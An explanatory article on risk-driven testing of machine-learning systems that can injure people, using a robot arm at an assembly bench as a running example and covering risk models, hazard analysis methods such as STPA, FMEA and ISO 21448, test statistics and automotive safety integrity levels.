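# Risk-driven testing of safety-critical machine-learning systems

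## What is risk-driven testing, and why do learned systems need it?

Risk-driven testing is a way of choosing which tests to run on a system when there are too many to run them all. Engineers estimate, for each part of the system or each situation it may meet, how probable a failure is and how much harm it would do. They then run most of their tests where the estimated risk is highest. Software companies have used this method since the 1990s, usually under the name risk-based testing. Engineers now also apply it to systems with machine-learned components whose failures can injure people, such as self-driving cars and factory robots.

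In a hypothetical example, a robot arm passes components to a worker at an assembly bench. A camera films the bench, and a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from labelled images instead of following rules a programmer wrote) marks every hand in the picture. One requirement is that the arm must slow to a crawl whenever a hand comes within half a metre. A *failure* is an observed breach of a requirement, such as the arm keeping its speed when a hand is 40 centimetres away. A *hazard* is a state or situation that can lead to harm, such as the arm moving fast beside a hand. A hazard can arise without a failure, for instance when a worker lunges across the bench too quickly for any arm to brake in time.

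*Likelihood* is how probable a failure is in a stated period or number of uses, say per thousand reaches into the workspace. *Severity*, which software testers usually call impact, is how much harm the failure does, such as a bruise at low speed or a broken wrist at high speed. *Risk* combines likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends partly on *exposure*, which is how often the system meets a given situation in use. If a model misses blue gloves one time in ten, that matters little on a line where nobody wears them. The *operational profile* describes how often each situation occurs in real use, and the *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the designers intend the arm to work in (indoor light, one worker at a time).

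Suppose the factory has a *test budget* of 1,000 supervised runs with a dummy hand, the most it can pay for before the arm goes into service. A hand may be bare or gloved, empty or holding a screwdriver, in full view or half hidden under a part, and lit by low sun or a failing lamp. With more conditions like these, the possible combinations soon outnumber the runs.

### The risk model

Most methods of risk-based testing rest on one small formula. For a *risk item* *a*, which is anything that receives a risk value and tests,

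R(a) = P(a) ∘ I(a)

where P is the likelihood of failure, I is its impact, and ∘ stands for whatever operation combines them. A risk item may be a requirement, a component, a hazard or a situation; "gloved hand, arm at full speed" would be one. Sorting the items by R gives a *risk ranking*.

Often ∘ is multiplication. If the arm fails once in 500 reaches and each failure injures someone for ten working days, the expected loss is 0.02 working days per reach. Testers seldom have such figures. They usually have labels like low, medium and high, which they can put in order but cannot meaningfully multiply, because coding the labels as 1, 2 and 3 does not make "high" three times as bad as "low". In that case ∘ can pair the two values and place the item in a cell of a grid, with a rule for each cell. The rules might require thorough testing for every high-severity item, whatever its likelihood.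 Multiplication can also give a frequent nuisance and a rare maiming the same score. *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches* (Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker, 2018) recommends keeping likelihood and severity separate when sorting items into risk levels.

### Where risk enters the work

Felderer and colleagues divide testing into five phases, and engineers can use risk to guide each one. In *planning*, they decide what to test, which techniques to use, who will do the testing, and when to stop. For the arm, they would rank the situations and might write a stopping rule such as "no failures in 300 runs for any high-severity item". In *design*, they turn the plan into test cases. A risk-based coverage measure counts how many of the identified hazards and safeguards the tests touch, whereas ordinary measures count how much of the code or how many of the requirements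 they touch.

*Implementation* means building what the tests need. The team uses risk to help decide which tests to automate, so it might build a motorised rig for the gloved-hand tests and leave the rest to a person holding a dummy hand on a stick. At this stage the team also decides what to log. A *risk metric* is a number computed during a run, such as distance or contact force, that shows how near the run came to harm. Unless the team logs it, a near miss looks the same as a comfortable pass.

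During *execution*, the team usually tests the highest-risk cases first, so that if time runs out, only the least important tests are left undone. *Evaluation* then compares the results with the risk estimates. If the system passes 200 runs with gloved hands but fails two of ten with hands holding tools, which were ranked near the bottom, the ranking was wrong and the team should shift its remaining runs towards hands holding tools. The team must also decide whether to repair the system, test further or stop, based on the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after testing and repair.

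### Origins in commercial software

The method developed in projects where the harm was mostly financial. *Risk Based Testing and Metrics* (Amland, 1999) describes an early case, a retail banking system of about 730,000 lines of code delivered in 1995. Writing every test script in advance would have taken eight to ten people in each of two teams, and the vendor could spare only one senior analyst for each. It therefore agreed with its customer to test every function to a minimum level and to add tests where a fault was most probable and most costly. Specialists who had not worked on the minimum tests carried out the additional ones. To estimate the probability of a fault, Amland's method scores each function from 1 to 3 on indicators such as size, complexity and recent change, and weights the scores.

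In November 1999, the same month as Amland's conference talk, the software tester James Bach published a more informal account, *Risk-Based Testing* (reposted in 2008). It defines the practice in three steps: list the risks in order of priority, run tests that explore each one, and shift the effort as risks fade and new ones appear. Bach relied on experienced judgement and had never worked on a project where a rigorous statistical analysis seemed worthwhile. For products whose failure would be extremely grave, he refers readers to the safety engineering literature instead. He also warns that a risk analysis "may be very wrong" and advises spending at least a quarter of the effort on tests chosen for reasons other than risk.

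Redmill (2004), in *Exploring risk-based testing and its implications*, brought the subject into a research journal. Redmill also proposed ranking risks by likelihood alone or severity alone, which is useful when nobody can estimate the other factor. Later, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international series of software testing standards, made risk part of test planning. Großmann, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards*, describe the steps in the series' 2013 edition: planners review recorded risks, look for others that testing could address, assign each a level, choose how to treat it, and design the test strategy accordingly. They also found that the testing standards they examined are mostly abstract about how to carry out these steps. In November 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025), a specification that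 applies the series to AI systems and uses the risks of those systems to select suitable tests.

### What changes with a learned component

In a conventional controller, the rule about half a metre would appear in the code as a comparison between two numbers. A tester could find it and try 49, 50 and 51 centimetres. The hand detector has no line of code that defines a hand, so its training data serve as the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every input. Safety then depends on the network responding sensibly to inputs that fall between its examples.

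Even a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256^307,200 different values, a number with about 740,000 digits. Almost all of those images are noise that no camera would record, but there are still more plausible images than any test set could contain. The National Academies judged that the available methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers still have to rely on testing.

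The errors are also unevenly spread. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and the system can learn to rely on the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A hand detector might similarly have learned to find skin tones against a grey bench. It would score well on a typical set of photographs but fail when a worker wore grey gloves. Testers therefore have reason to look beyond average accuracy and to guess where the system is likely to be weak.

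Retraining can also change behaviour that has already been tested. When a programmer edits one function, colleagues can often trace which other parts depend on it and retest those. But retraining a network on pictures of grey gloves may adjust weights throughout it, and the network may then fail a test on bare hands in low sun that it passed last month. Systems that keep encountering new kinds of object need regular retraining, so the test budget has to allow for repeating earlier tests.

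Finally, an error in the network's output does not necessarily cause harm. Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second and the arm moves at one metre per second. If the network misses the hand in a single image, the arm travels about three centimetres before the next one, and a sensible controller will hardly react. If it misses the hand in fifteen images in a row, the arm covers the whole half metre. The accuracy score is the same whether the fifteen misses are scattered or consecutive.

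### Offline and online testing

This is why it matters where a model is tested. *Offline testing* runs the model alone on stored inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers. *Online testing* runs the model inside the whole system, usually in a simulator, where its outputs move the arm or steer the car and so change what the camera records next. Offline tests are generally cheap and fast. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presented the first empirical comparison of the two and noted that researchers had given offline testing far more attention.

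*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a broader follow-up by the same group, found that offline testing cannot replace online testing for automated driving systems. Online tests exposed many safety violations that offline tests had missed. Large prediction errors found offline always led to severe violations online, so they are a real warning, but a good offline result is only weak evidence of safety. The group also hoped to save money by using offline tests wherever they were as accurate as online ones, but could not identify any such situations. These results are about driving, where a small steering error shifts the car and so produces an unfamiliar camera image. The arm also has a feedback loop, since a worker who sees it coming will move, so the same caution seems reasonable there.

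### Why an even spread of tests runs out

Online runs are slow, and a small number of them can establish surprisingly little. Suppose the arm completes *n* independent runs without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate per run. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

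(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate may still be as high as 0.3%. If the worker reaches into the workspace 400 times a shift, that could mean more than one failure every shift. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs, or more than five and a half years of continuous testing at a minute per run. The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Fifty runs with the same dummy hand under the same lamp are closer to one run repeated. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again from zero after retraining.

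Dividing the runs among situations leaves less evidence about each one. If the team spreads its 1,000 runs evenly over 20 situations, each gets 50, and seeing no failures in a situation only bounds its failure rate at about 6%. Now suppose that one situation, a gloved hand beside an arm at full speed, could break a wrist, while the others could cause a bruise at most. Giving that situation 500 runs lowers its bound to 0.6%, but leaves the other nineteen with about 26 runs each and a bound of about 11%. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the team has judged the severities correctly. *Random testing* draws its tests from a fixed distribution without using risk, so it does not depend on those judgments. It is the usual baseline for judging whether ranking situations by risk improves testing.

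A success rate also leaves out the severity of failures, however well it is measured, and it is hard to interpret without the number of trials. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling robots in November 2026. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose the number of trials. Both 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 are 96%, but the smaller trial is compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

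Even knowing the number of trials, a safety engineer would want to know what happened in the other 4%. Putting a bracket in the wrong slot would count as one unsuccessful attempt, and so would flinging a metal bracket at a worker or hitting them with the arm, although the first wastes a few seconds and the others could injure someone.

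## How are the possible failure points found?

A risk ranking can include only the failure points that someone has listed. Engineers find them by searching in two directions. They can start from a harm, such as a broken wrist, and work back through what would have to happen first. This is good at exposing dangerous combinations of parts that each work properly. They can also start from a component, such as the camera, ask how it might go wrong, and follow the consequences forward to see whether anyone would get hurt. This is good at exposing weak parts that nobody had connected with an injury. Neither search guarantees a complete list. An analysis of one collaborative-robot cell missed hazards that testing later exposed, and some accidents have come from hazards nobody had listed.

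### Working back from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a backward method that treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens because a person or a machine gave an unsafe command, or because a safe command did not take effect. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

The analysts first name the *losses* they want to prevent, such as injury or damage to the vehicle, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here must be a state of the whole system that its designers can control, such as "arm moves fast within half a metre of a hand". "Camera failure" does not qualify because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and the handbook warns that naming components this early makes other causes easy to overlook. The handbook suggests starting with no more than seven to ten hazards.

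Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of which parts command which others and what information comes back. At the assembly bench, a speed controller commands the motors, the camera and hand detector report where the hands are, and a supervisor can stop everything.

In the third step, they take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. The handbook lists four possibilities and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brake. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the arm's "slow down" command.

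| How the command is unsafe | Automatic aircraft brake | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| It does not come | No braking after landing | Arm keeps its speed beside a hand |
| It comes in the wrong circumstances | Braking during a normal takeoff | Arm slows while pressing a hand against the bench, which prolongs the squeeze |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Arm slows only after reaching the hand |
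| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft reaches taxiing speed | Arm speeds up again while the hand is still close |

The last step is to find *causal factors*, the reasons an unsafe command might occur. The controller may break down or follow a badly designed rule. It may also hold wrong information about the state of the system, a cause that a list of broken parts can miss. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the anti-skid function releases and reapplies the brakes, the measured wheel speed briefly drops to zero, and the controller registers that the aircraft has stopped. It then withholds braking mid-landing. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a similar case in a spacecraft lander. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, the computer received a touchdown signal, and it switched off the thruster while the craft was still in the air.

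Each causal factor suggests a test, because it supplies a starting state, a disturbance and a required response. In the last row of the table, for example, the detector might lose a hand that passes behind a part. The tester would slide the dummy hand behind a bracket 30 centimetres from the arm and check that the arm keeps crawling. Abdulkhaleq automated much of this translation for software, with algorithms that turn unsafe scenarios into formal constraints and generate test cases from a model of safe behaviour. Analysts can trace every test back to a loss, which gives them a starting point for judging severity.

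### Working forward from components

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the components. Engineers list each component, what it is supposed to do, and its *failure modes*, the ways it could stop doing that job. They then trace the effect of each failure mode on neighbouring parts, the whole system and people. They add the likely causes and any existing means of detection, rate the entries, and decide which need a design change or a test.

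For the bench camera, one line of the worksheet might trace how oil on the lens blurs the images, so that the detector misses a hand and the arm, moving at full speed, breaks someone's wrist. The test for this is to smear the lens a little more each time and record when the detector first misses the dummy hand. Another line might concern a loose cable. If the controller treats a missing image as meaning that no hand is present, the arm will run at full speed without a working camera. Unplugging the cable during a run would show within a few seconds whether this happens.

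Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does not suit AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails *systematically*, meaning the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. Khlaaf adds that a component-by-component worksheet leaves out behaviour that emerges only from the whole system. The objection is persuasive for the hand detector, which does not wear out and whose worst errors may come from a gap in its training data. It is weaker for the lens, cable and motors around the detector, which wear out and break. A team can reasonably keep FMEA for those parts, provided it does not treat the finished worksheet as an analysis of the detector.

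### Triggering conditions

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, is a car-industry standard for the hazards that remain when nothing is broken. It calls the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The hazards come from *functional insufficiencies*, meaning that the specification is incomplete or that the system, built as specified, does not perform well enough.

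An insufficiency may have no effect until the vehicle meets a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the driving situation that causes an unsafe reaction. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on the motorway. This can happen even when the camera, computer and brakes are all working properly.

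This way of thinking suits perception models because their errors are repeatable rather than random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. If it misreads a sign in one image, it will do so whenever that image recurs, and probably when a similar one does. The tester therefore needs to find out which conditions produce the error and how often vehicles meet them.

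According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers following the standard first define the operational design domain, then identify triggering conditions within it, build scenarios around them, and derive concrete tests judged by how the vehicle responds. On the assembly bench, a triggering condition might be low sun that washes out the edge of a hand. The test would place a lamp at a shallow angle, move the dummy hand to 60, 50 and 40 centimetres, and count a failure if the arm does not slow inside the half-metre limit.

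Conventional algorithms have triggering conditions too. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies the standard to a motorway planner that chooses a car's path by numerical optimisation. For simplicity, the design assumes one road friction value, with a tolerance, for the whole area the car could reach in the next six seconds, which is about 217 metres of road at 130 kilometres an hour. A patch of ice more slippery than the tolerance allows could make the planned path unsafe even if the code has no bugs.

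Finding triggering conditions still depends heavily on experience. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis from Munich, found no mature method for identifying them systematically and proposed a structured vocabulary that links scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a more automated approach, which turns conditions such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages into layouts that a simulator can run, and flags any layout in which the navigation software crosses a safety boundary. The framework classes the flagged layouts as unknown, unsafe scenarios. The layouts may well be new, but they are arrangements of conditions that somebody had already named, so a framework given only obstacles and gaps would not identify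 glare as a condition to test.

### A risk model for a robot cell

In *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) combined harms, situations and triggering conditions for collaborative robots in one diagram. They started from RiskML, a modelling language first used for the risks of choosing open-source software. Their example is a cell in which a robot arm picks objects off a conveyor belt and sorts them into buckets by shape and colour. The operator teaches the arm by demonstration and corrects it with gestures, so the two share the space above the belt.

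The extended language has seven main concepts. An *actor* is someone with a stake in the system, such as the operator. A *goal* is something the actor wants, here that the arm and the operator never touch. A *situation* is the set of circumstances in which a risk exists, such as close interaction, and an *indicator* is a characteristic that marks it, such as the arm and the operator both being in the shared space. An *event* is a change that affects a goal, such as "insufficient distance". Its *condition* defines exactly when the event has happened, here when the distance between human and robot is less than *x*. The extension adds the *domain feature*, a measurable property of the surroundings that affects the learned component, such as the lighting, the speed of the operator's movements or the position of the camera.

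Reading the diagram from bottom to top gives a risk item. At certain values of the domain features, close interaction exposes the cell to insufficient distance. This has some likelihood of occurring and would defeat the goal of avoiding contact. The modeller gives each feature a range, such as 0 to 2 metres per second for the operator's movements, and the ranges together define the space to search for tests.

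Adigun, Camilli and colleagues ran such a search in a robot simulator (*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, 2021). In their example, raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second turned a safe run into a breach of the safety zone. The objects and the arm both moved faster, but their timing no longer matched, and the last object fell off the end of the belt. By then, the operator's left hand was very close to the arm and partly out of the camera's view.

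The breach did not require the hand to come any closer than before, because the safety zone grows with the arm's speed. A simplified calculation shows by how much. Let *v* be the arm's speed, *h* the speed of an approaching hand, *t* the arm's reaction time and *a* its braking rate. The arm needs *t* + *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and in that time the two can close a distance of

x = h(t + v/a) + vt + v²/2a

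Suppose the hand moves at 1 metre per second, and the arm reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Then *x* is about 43 centimetres at an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second and just over a metre at 1.5 metres per second. A hand resting 80 centimetres away is outside the zone at the lower speed but well inside it at the higher speed.

Adigun and colleagues describe this one breach as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often a faster belt would endanger anyone. It does show that tests should vary production settings even when they look harmless.

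### Why test with lighting and belt speed instead of pixels?

Researchers can also look for failures by altering the pixels of an image until the network gives a wrong answer. Adigun and colleagues object that many of the resulting images are unrealistic, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the factory. When a simulator changes the lighting or moves the operator, it redraws the whole scene, so the detector receives an image that a camera could plausibly record. The number of possible tests also becomes small enough to search. Five domain features with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, though that is still too many to run in full. Altering a stored image could not have revealed the conveyor-belt breach, because it depended on how the objects, arm and operator moved over time.

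Domain features also make the results easier to use. Adigun and colleagues label each simulated run as compliant or not and fit a *decision tree*, a set of yes-or-no questions that separates the two groups. In their example, an illuminance below 100 lux was very likely to lead to a violation. The factory can then install brighter lamps, or the engineers can retrain the detector on dark scenes. Engineers can also determine the exposure by measuring how often the light in the factory drops that low, which they can't do for a pattern of altered pixels.

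The weakness is that a person chooses the features. If the modeller leaves out glove colour, the search will never vary it, and misses caused by the gloves may appear in the decision tree as effects of the lighting.

### Risks in the data and the model

Some weak points come from how the model was made, and testers can look for those with a checklist. Stuart Reid, who convenes the working group behind the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 testing standards, groups dozens of risks and various types of test under the same three headings (input data, the model and its development). Reid explicitly pairs only a few of the risks, including biased training data, with a particular test. The other pairings in this table are based on what each test measures.

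| Risk | What it might look like at the bench | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | Most of the pictured hands are bare and light-skinned | Compare miss rates across skin tones and glove types |
| Missing data | No picture shows a hand holding a tool | Count the training images for each combination of conditions and test the empty ones |
| Drift, a change in the inputs after deployment | The factory installs different lamps | Label a sample of recent images every month and compare the miss rate with the original one |
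| Poor calibration | Detections marked "95% confident" are right 70% of the time | Group outputs by stated confidence and check the accuracy of each group |
| Retraining | The new version handles grey gloves but loses bare hands in low sun | Run both versions on the same tests and examine each case that only the new one fails |

Poor calibration is easy to overlook because a network's final scores look like probabilities. In *Testing ML-based Systems*, Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) warn that people often misread these scores as the network's confidence, although a model can be uncertain while its top score is high. They also argue that one wrong answer does not prove a defect in a statistical system, and that testers need many similar cases to show that the error rate is too high. That is sensible for judging a requirement about averages, but if the wrong answer is a missed hand beside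 a fast robot arm, the team should investigate it without waiting for a statistically significant result.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, turn a checklist of this sort into a procedure. The team picks a type of defect and a measure that reveals it, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting the test set covers. If the measure falls short of its target, the team adds images. It then checks whether the model does worse on the enlarged set, as it should if the new images are hard, and moves on to another type of defect. Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer images than covering every complete combination. Ten conditions with four settings each have over a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs, and each image covers 45 pairs. Sahu and Carlan caution that some combinations, such as sun, snow and a rainbow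 together, hardly ever occur, so somebody has to discard them.

They tried the procedure on a stop-sign recogniser and on a model that marks railway track in images. Both models scored worse on the enlarged test sets, so the new images uncovered weaknesses. But a lower score does not show which of the extra errors could hurt anyone, and the team would still have to trace those errors forward to a hazard.

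The risk item can be a single column of data. Many learned systems take in tables of sensor readings instead of images. These tables can have thousands of columns, also called features, so checking every one thoroughly is impractical. In 2019 Foidl and Felderer proposed *risk-based data validation*, which applies the usual formula of likelihood and impact to each column. Likelihood is the chance that the column contains poor data, judged from its source, suspicious patterns in its values and the quality of the software that delivers it. Impact is how strongly the column influences the model's predictions.

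Suppose a model predicts when the arm's brake will wear out. An unreliable humidity sensor that the model barely uses needs only a simple range check. A brake-temperature reading that passes through three conversion programs and dominates the prediction needs checks for missing values, wrong units and sudden jumps. The proposal was conceptual, and it measures a column's impact on the predictions, not the severity of the harm an error could cause. A column can have a large effect on predictions that put nobody at risk, while a column with little overall effect may matter only in the rare case when the brake is about to fail.

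### From a hazard to a required accuracy

Once a team has linked a hazard to a model's errors, it needs to know how many errors are too many before it can say whether a test result is a failure. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derived such a limit for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

The derivation starts from the hazard, which is the loss of the warning. An earlier safety assessment rated this hazard as minor because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves. The assessment allowed a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, so Pai uses half that figure, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

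The system examines twelve images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. The result equals the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which brings the probability of missing a sign down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that is right only 90% of the time on single images could thus overlook just one sign in 20,000.

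Pai also calculates how many test images are enough to measure *p*. The chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) must be at most one in a thousand. A standard bound that holds for any distribution of images shows that 26,393 independent samples are enough.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. The system must detect the sign from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those metres, which leaves some 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images. If low sun blinds the camera in one image, it probably does so in the rest. In the extreme case, a network could miss every image on one approach in ten and none on the others. It would meet the 90% requirement exactly but miss signs 500 times as often as the safety limit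 allows.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify those requirements, including the original limit on missed signs, with realistic sequences. Each test should therefore cover a whole approach to a sign, with glare, rain and a dirty lens as triggering conditions. By the rule of three, supporting the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, which is far more demanding than collecting 26,393 separate images. Pai also leaves false alarms out of the calculation and expects the requirements to become stricter once they are included.

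## How are likelihood and severity estimated and combined?

Pai's limit on missed signs rested on two numbers: how many "No Entry" signs an aircraft meets per flight, and how often the warning system overlooks one. Engineers can split the likelihood of any failure in the same way. For a situation *s*,

P(failure in s) = P(s) × P(failure | s)

The exposure, P(s), is the probability that situation s arises. The *conditional failure probability*, P(failure | s), is how often the system fails once s has arisen. Summing P(s) × P(failure | s) over all situations gives the overall failure probability, as long as the situations do not overlap and together cover every case.

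Suppose the worker at the assembly bench wears gloves for 2% of reaches. The detector misses a gloved hand once in 20 reaches and a bare hand once in 1,000. Gloved hands account for 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 failures per reach, and bare hands for 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The two contribute almost equally, although the detector is fifty times worse with gloves. If the factory makes gloves compulsory, the failure rate rises from about 0.2% to 5% without any change to the detector. A team can predict this increase if it has estimated how often gloves are worn separately from how often the detector misses a gloved hand.

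A neural network can have a failure probability because its inputs are random, even if, as Khlaaf objects, software does not fail at random. The 5% for gloves means that the detector gets the hand wrong in one of every 20 gloved reaches at this bench. Different gloves or a different lamp could change the figure considerably.

### Where the estimates come from

Exposure comes from the operational profile, which engineers can build by counting situations in logs from the factory or the vehicle fleet. They can also look up some driving situations in a catalogue described in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). The German car industry association, VDA, compiled the catalogue from statistics and gave each situation an exposure class. Expert judgement has to fill gaps in the logs. For example, a fleet that stays in the depot on foggy mornings will record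 very little fog.

The best evidence for the conditional failure probability is earlier test results from the same situation. Field data can supplement these results if the model runs in *shadow mode*, processing live inputs while its outputs control nothing, but someone still has to establish the right answers before counting the errors. Where there are no results, testers use indirect signs, such as code complexity in Amland's method or data quality in Foidl and Felderer's. A model's own uncertainty can also indicate where it might fail.

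### Estimating failure situation by situation

In August 2026, researchers in Munich published a method that combines exposure and conditional failure probability. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each combination. With *r* successes in *n* trials and no prior knowledge, the estimated success rate is

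(r + 1) / (n + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), which shrinks as trials accumulate. The extra 1 and 2 act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a single result cannot push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

They tried this on YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, which they had trained on a large collection of driving images. The table shows how well it found people in images held back from training.

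| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The rate in fog at dawn or dusk was 25%, much lower than the overall 65%. The 25% is a rough estimate because only 22 people appeared in those conditions. If those 22 were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 45%, which is still well below the overall rate. Several of them may have appeared in the same picture, however, which would weaken the evidence.

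The number of failures also depends on exposure, meaning how often each situation occurs. The detector had 17 misses in fog at dawn or dusk and 1,484 in clear daytime, about 87 times as many, because clear days were much more common in the images. The situation where a detector performs worst may therefore add little to its overall failure rate. However, these proportions describe a collection of images, and a vehicle that works at a foggy harbour would need different weights. The method allows for this by storing beliefs about how often each situation occurs separately from the detection rates.

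The method can also account for uncertainty about which situation an image shows. If an image is 80% likely to show rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Wrong labels are harder to handle. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled results from clear days as fog, the estimate for fog rose quickly because there were few results from actual fog to offset the error.

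When the data are split finely, some categories contain almost no examples. Only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives a detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the estimate rests mostly on assumption. Herd and colleagues also point out that old results keep their full weight even if the model's performance has drifted, and that the total cannot include a situation nobody has defined. Their counts treat missing a person right in front of the car the same as missing one who is far away and half hidden, although the two misses differ in severity.

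### Severity classes for cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as brakes that engage by themselves. Engineers using it assume a malfunction has happened in a particular driving situation and rate severity, exposure and *controllability*, which is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) set out the classes for these ratings in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*.

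| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
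| 4 | (none) | Almost every drive | (none) |

The three classes determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the part. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, but when every class is 1 or above, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM). The level affects which tests the team runs. For example, the standard recommends injecting faults at levels A to C and highly recommends it at level D.

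*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a collection of 3,000 industrial risk assessments. In one example, a car is slowing from 40 kilometres an hour at a junction when it produces unwanted drive force, and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated this E4, S3 and C1, choosing C1 because the driver has room to react. The ratings add up to 8, which gives level B. A language model rated the same case C3, which raised it to level D.

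None of the three classes measures how often the malfunction occurs. ISO 26262 uses exposure but leaves out the conditional failure probability, because the level determines how hard engineers must work to keep that probability low. A team choosing tests for a finished detector still has to estimate that probability from its own results.

Controllability is also much less useful when nobody is driving. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), its rating generally rises to C3, because a passenger may be unable to take over. Johansson and Sanfridson raise the deeper problem that an automated vehicle's own decisions change the situations it meets. For example, a car that slows before a blind bend will less often be going fast when it meets a pedestrian. They propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of harm instead.

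### Force limits for robots

ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, also combines severity with the probability of harm. That probability depends on how often and how long people are near the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people can get out of the way. For example, harm is less likely when a worker can see a slow robot arm coming and step back than when the worker's hand is already between the gripper and the bench.

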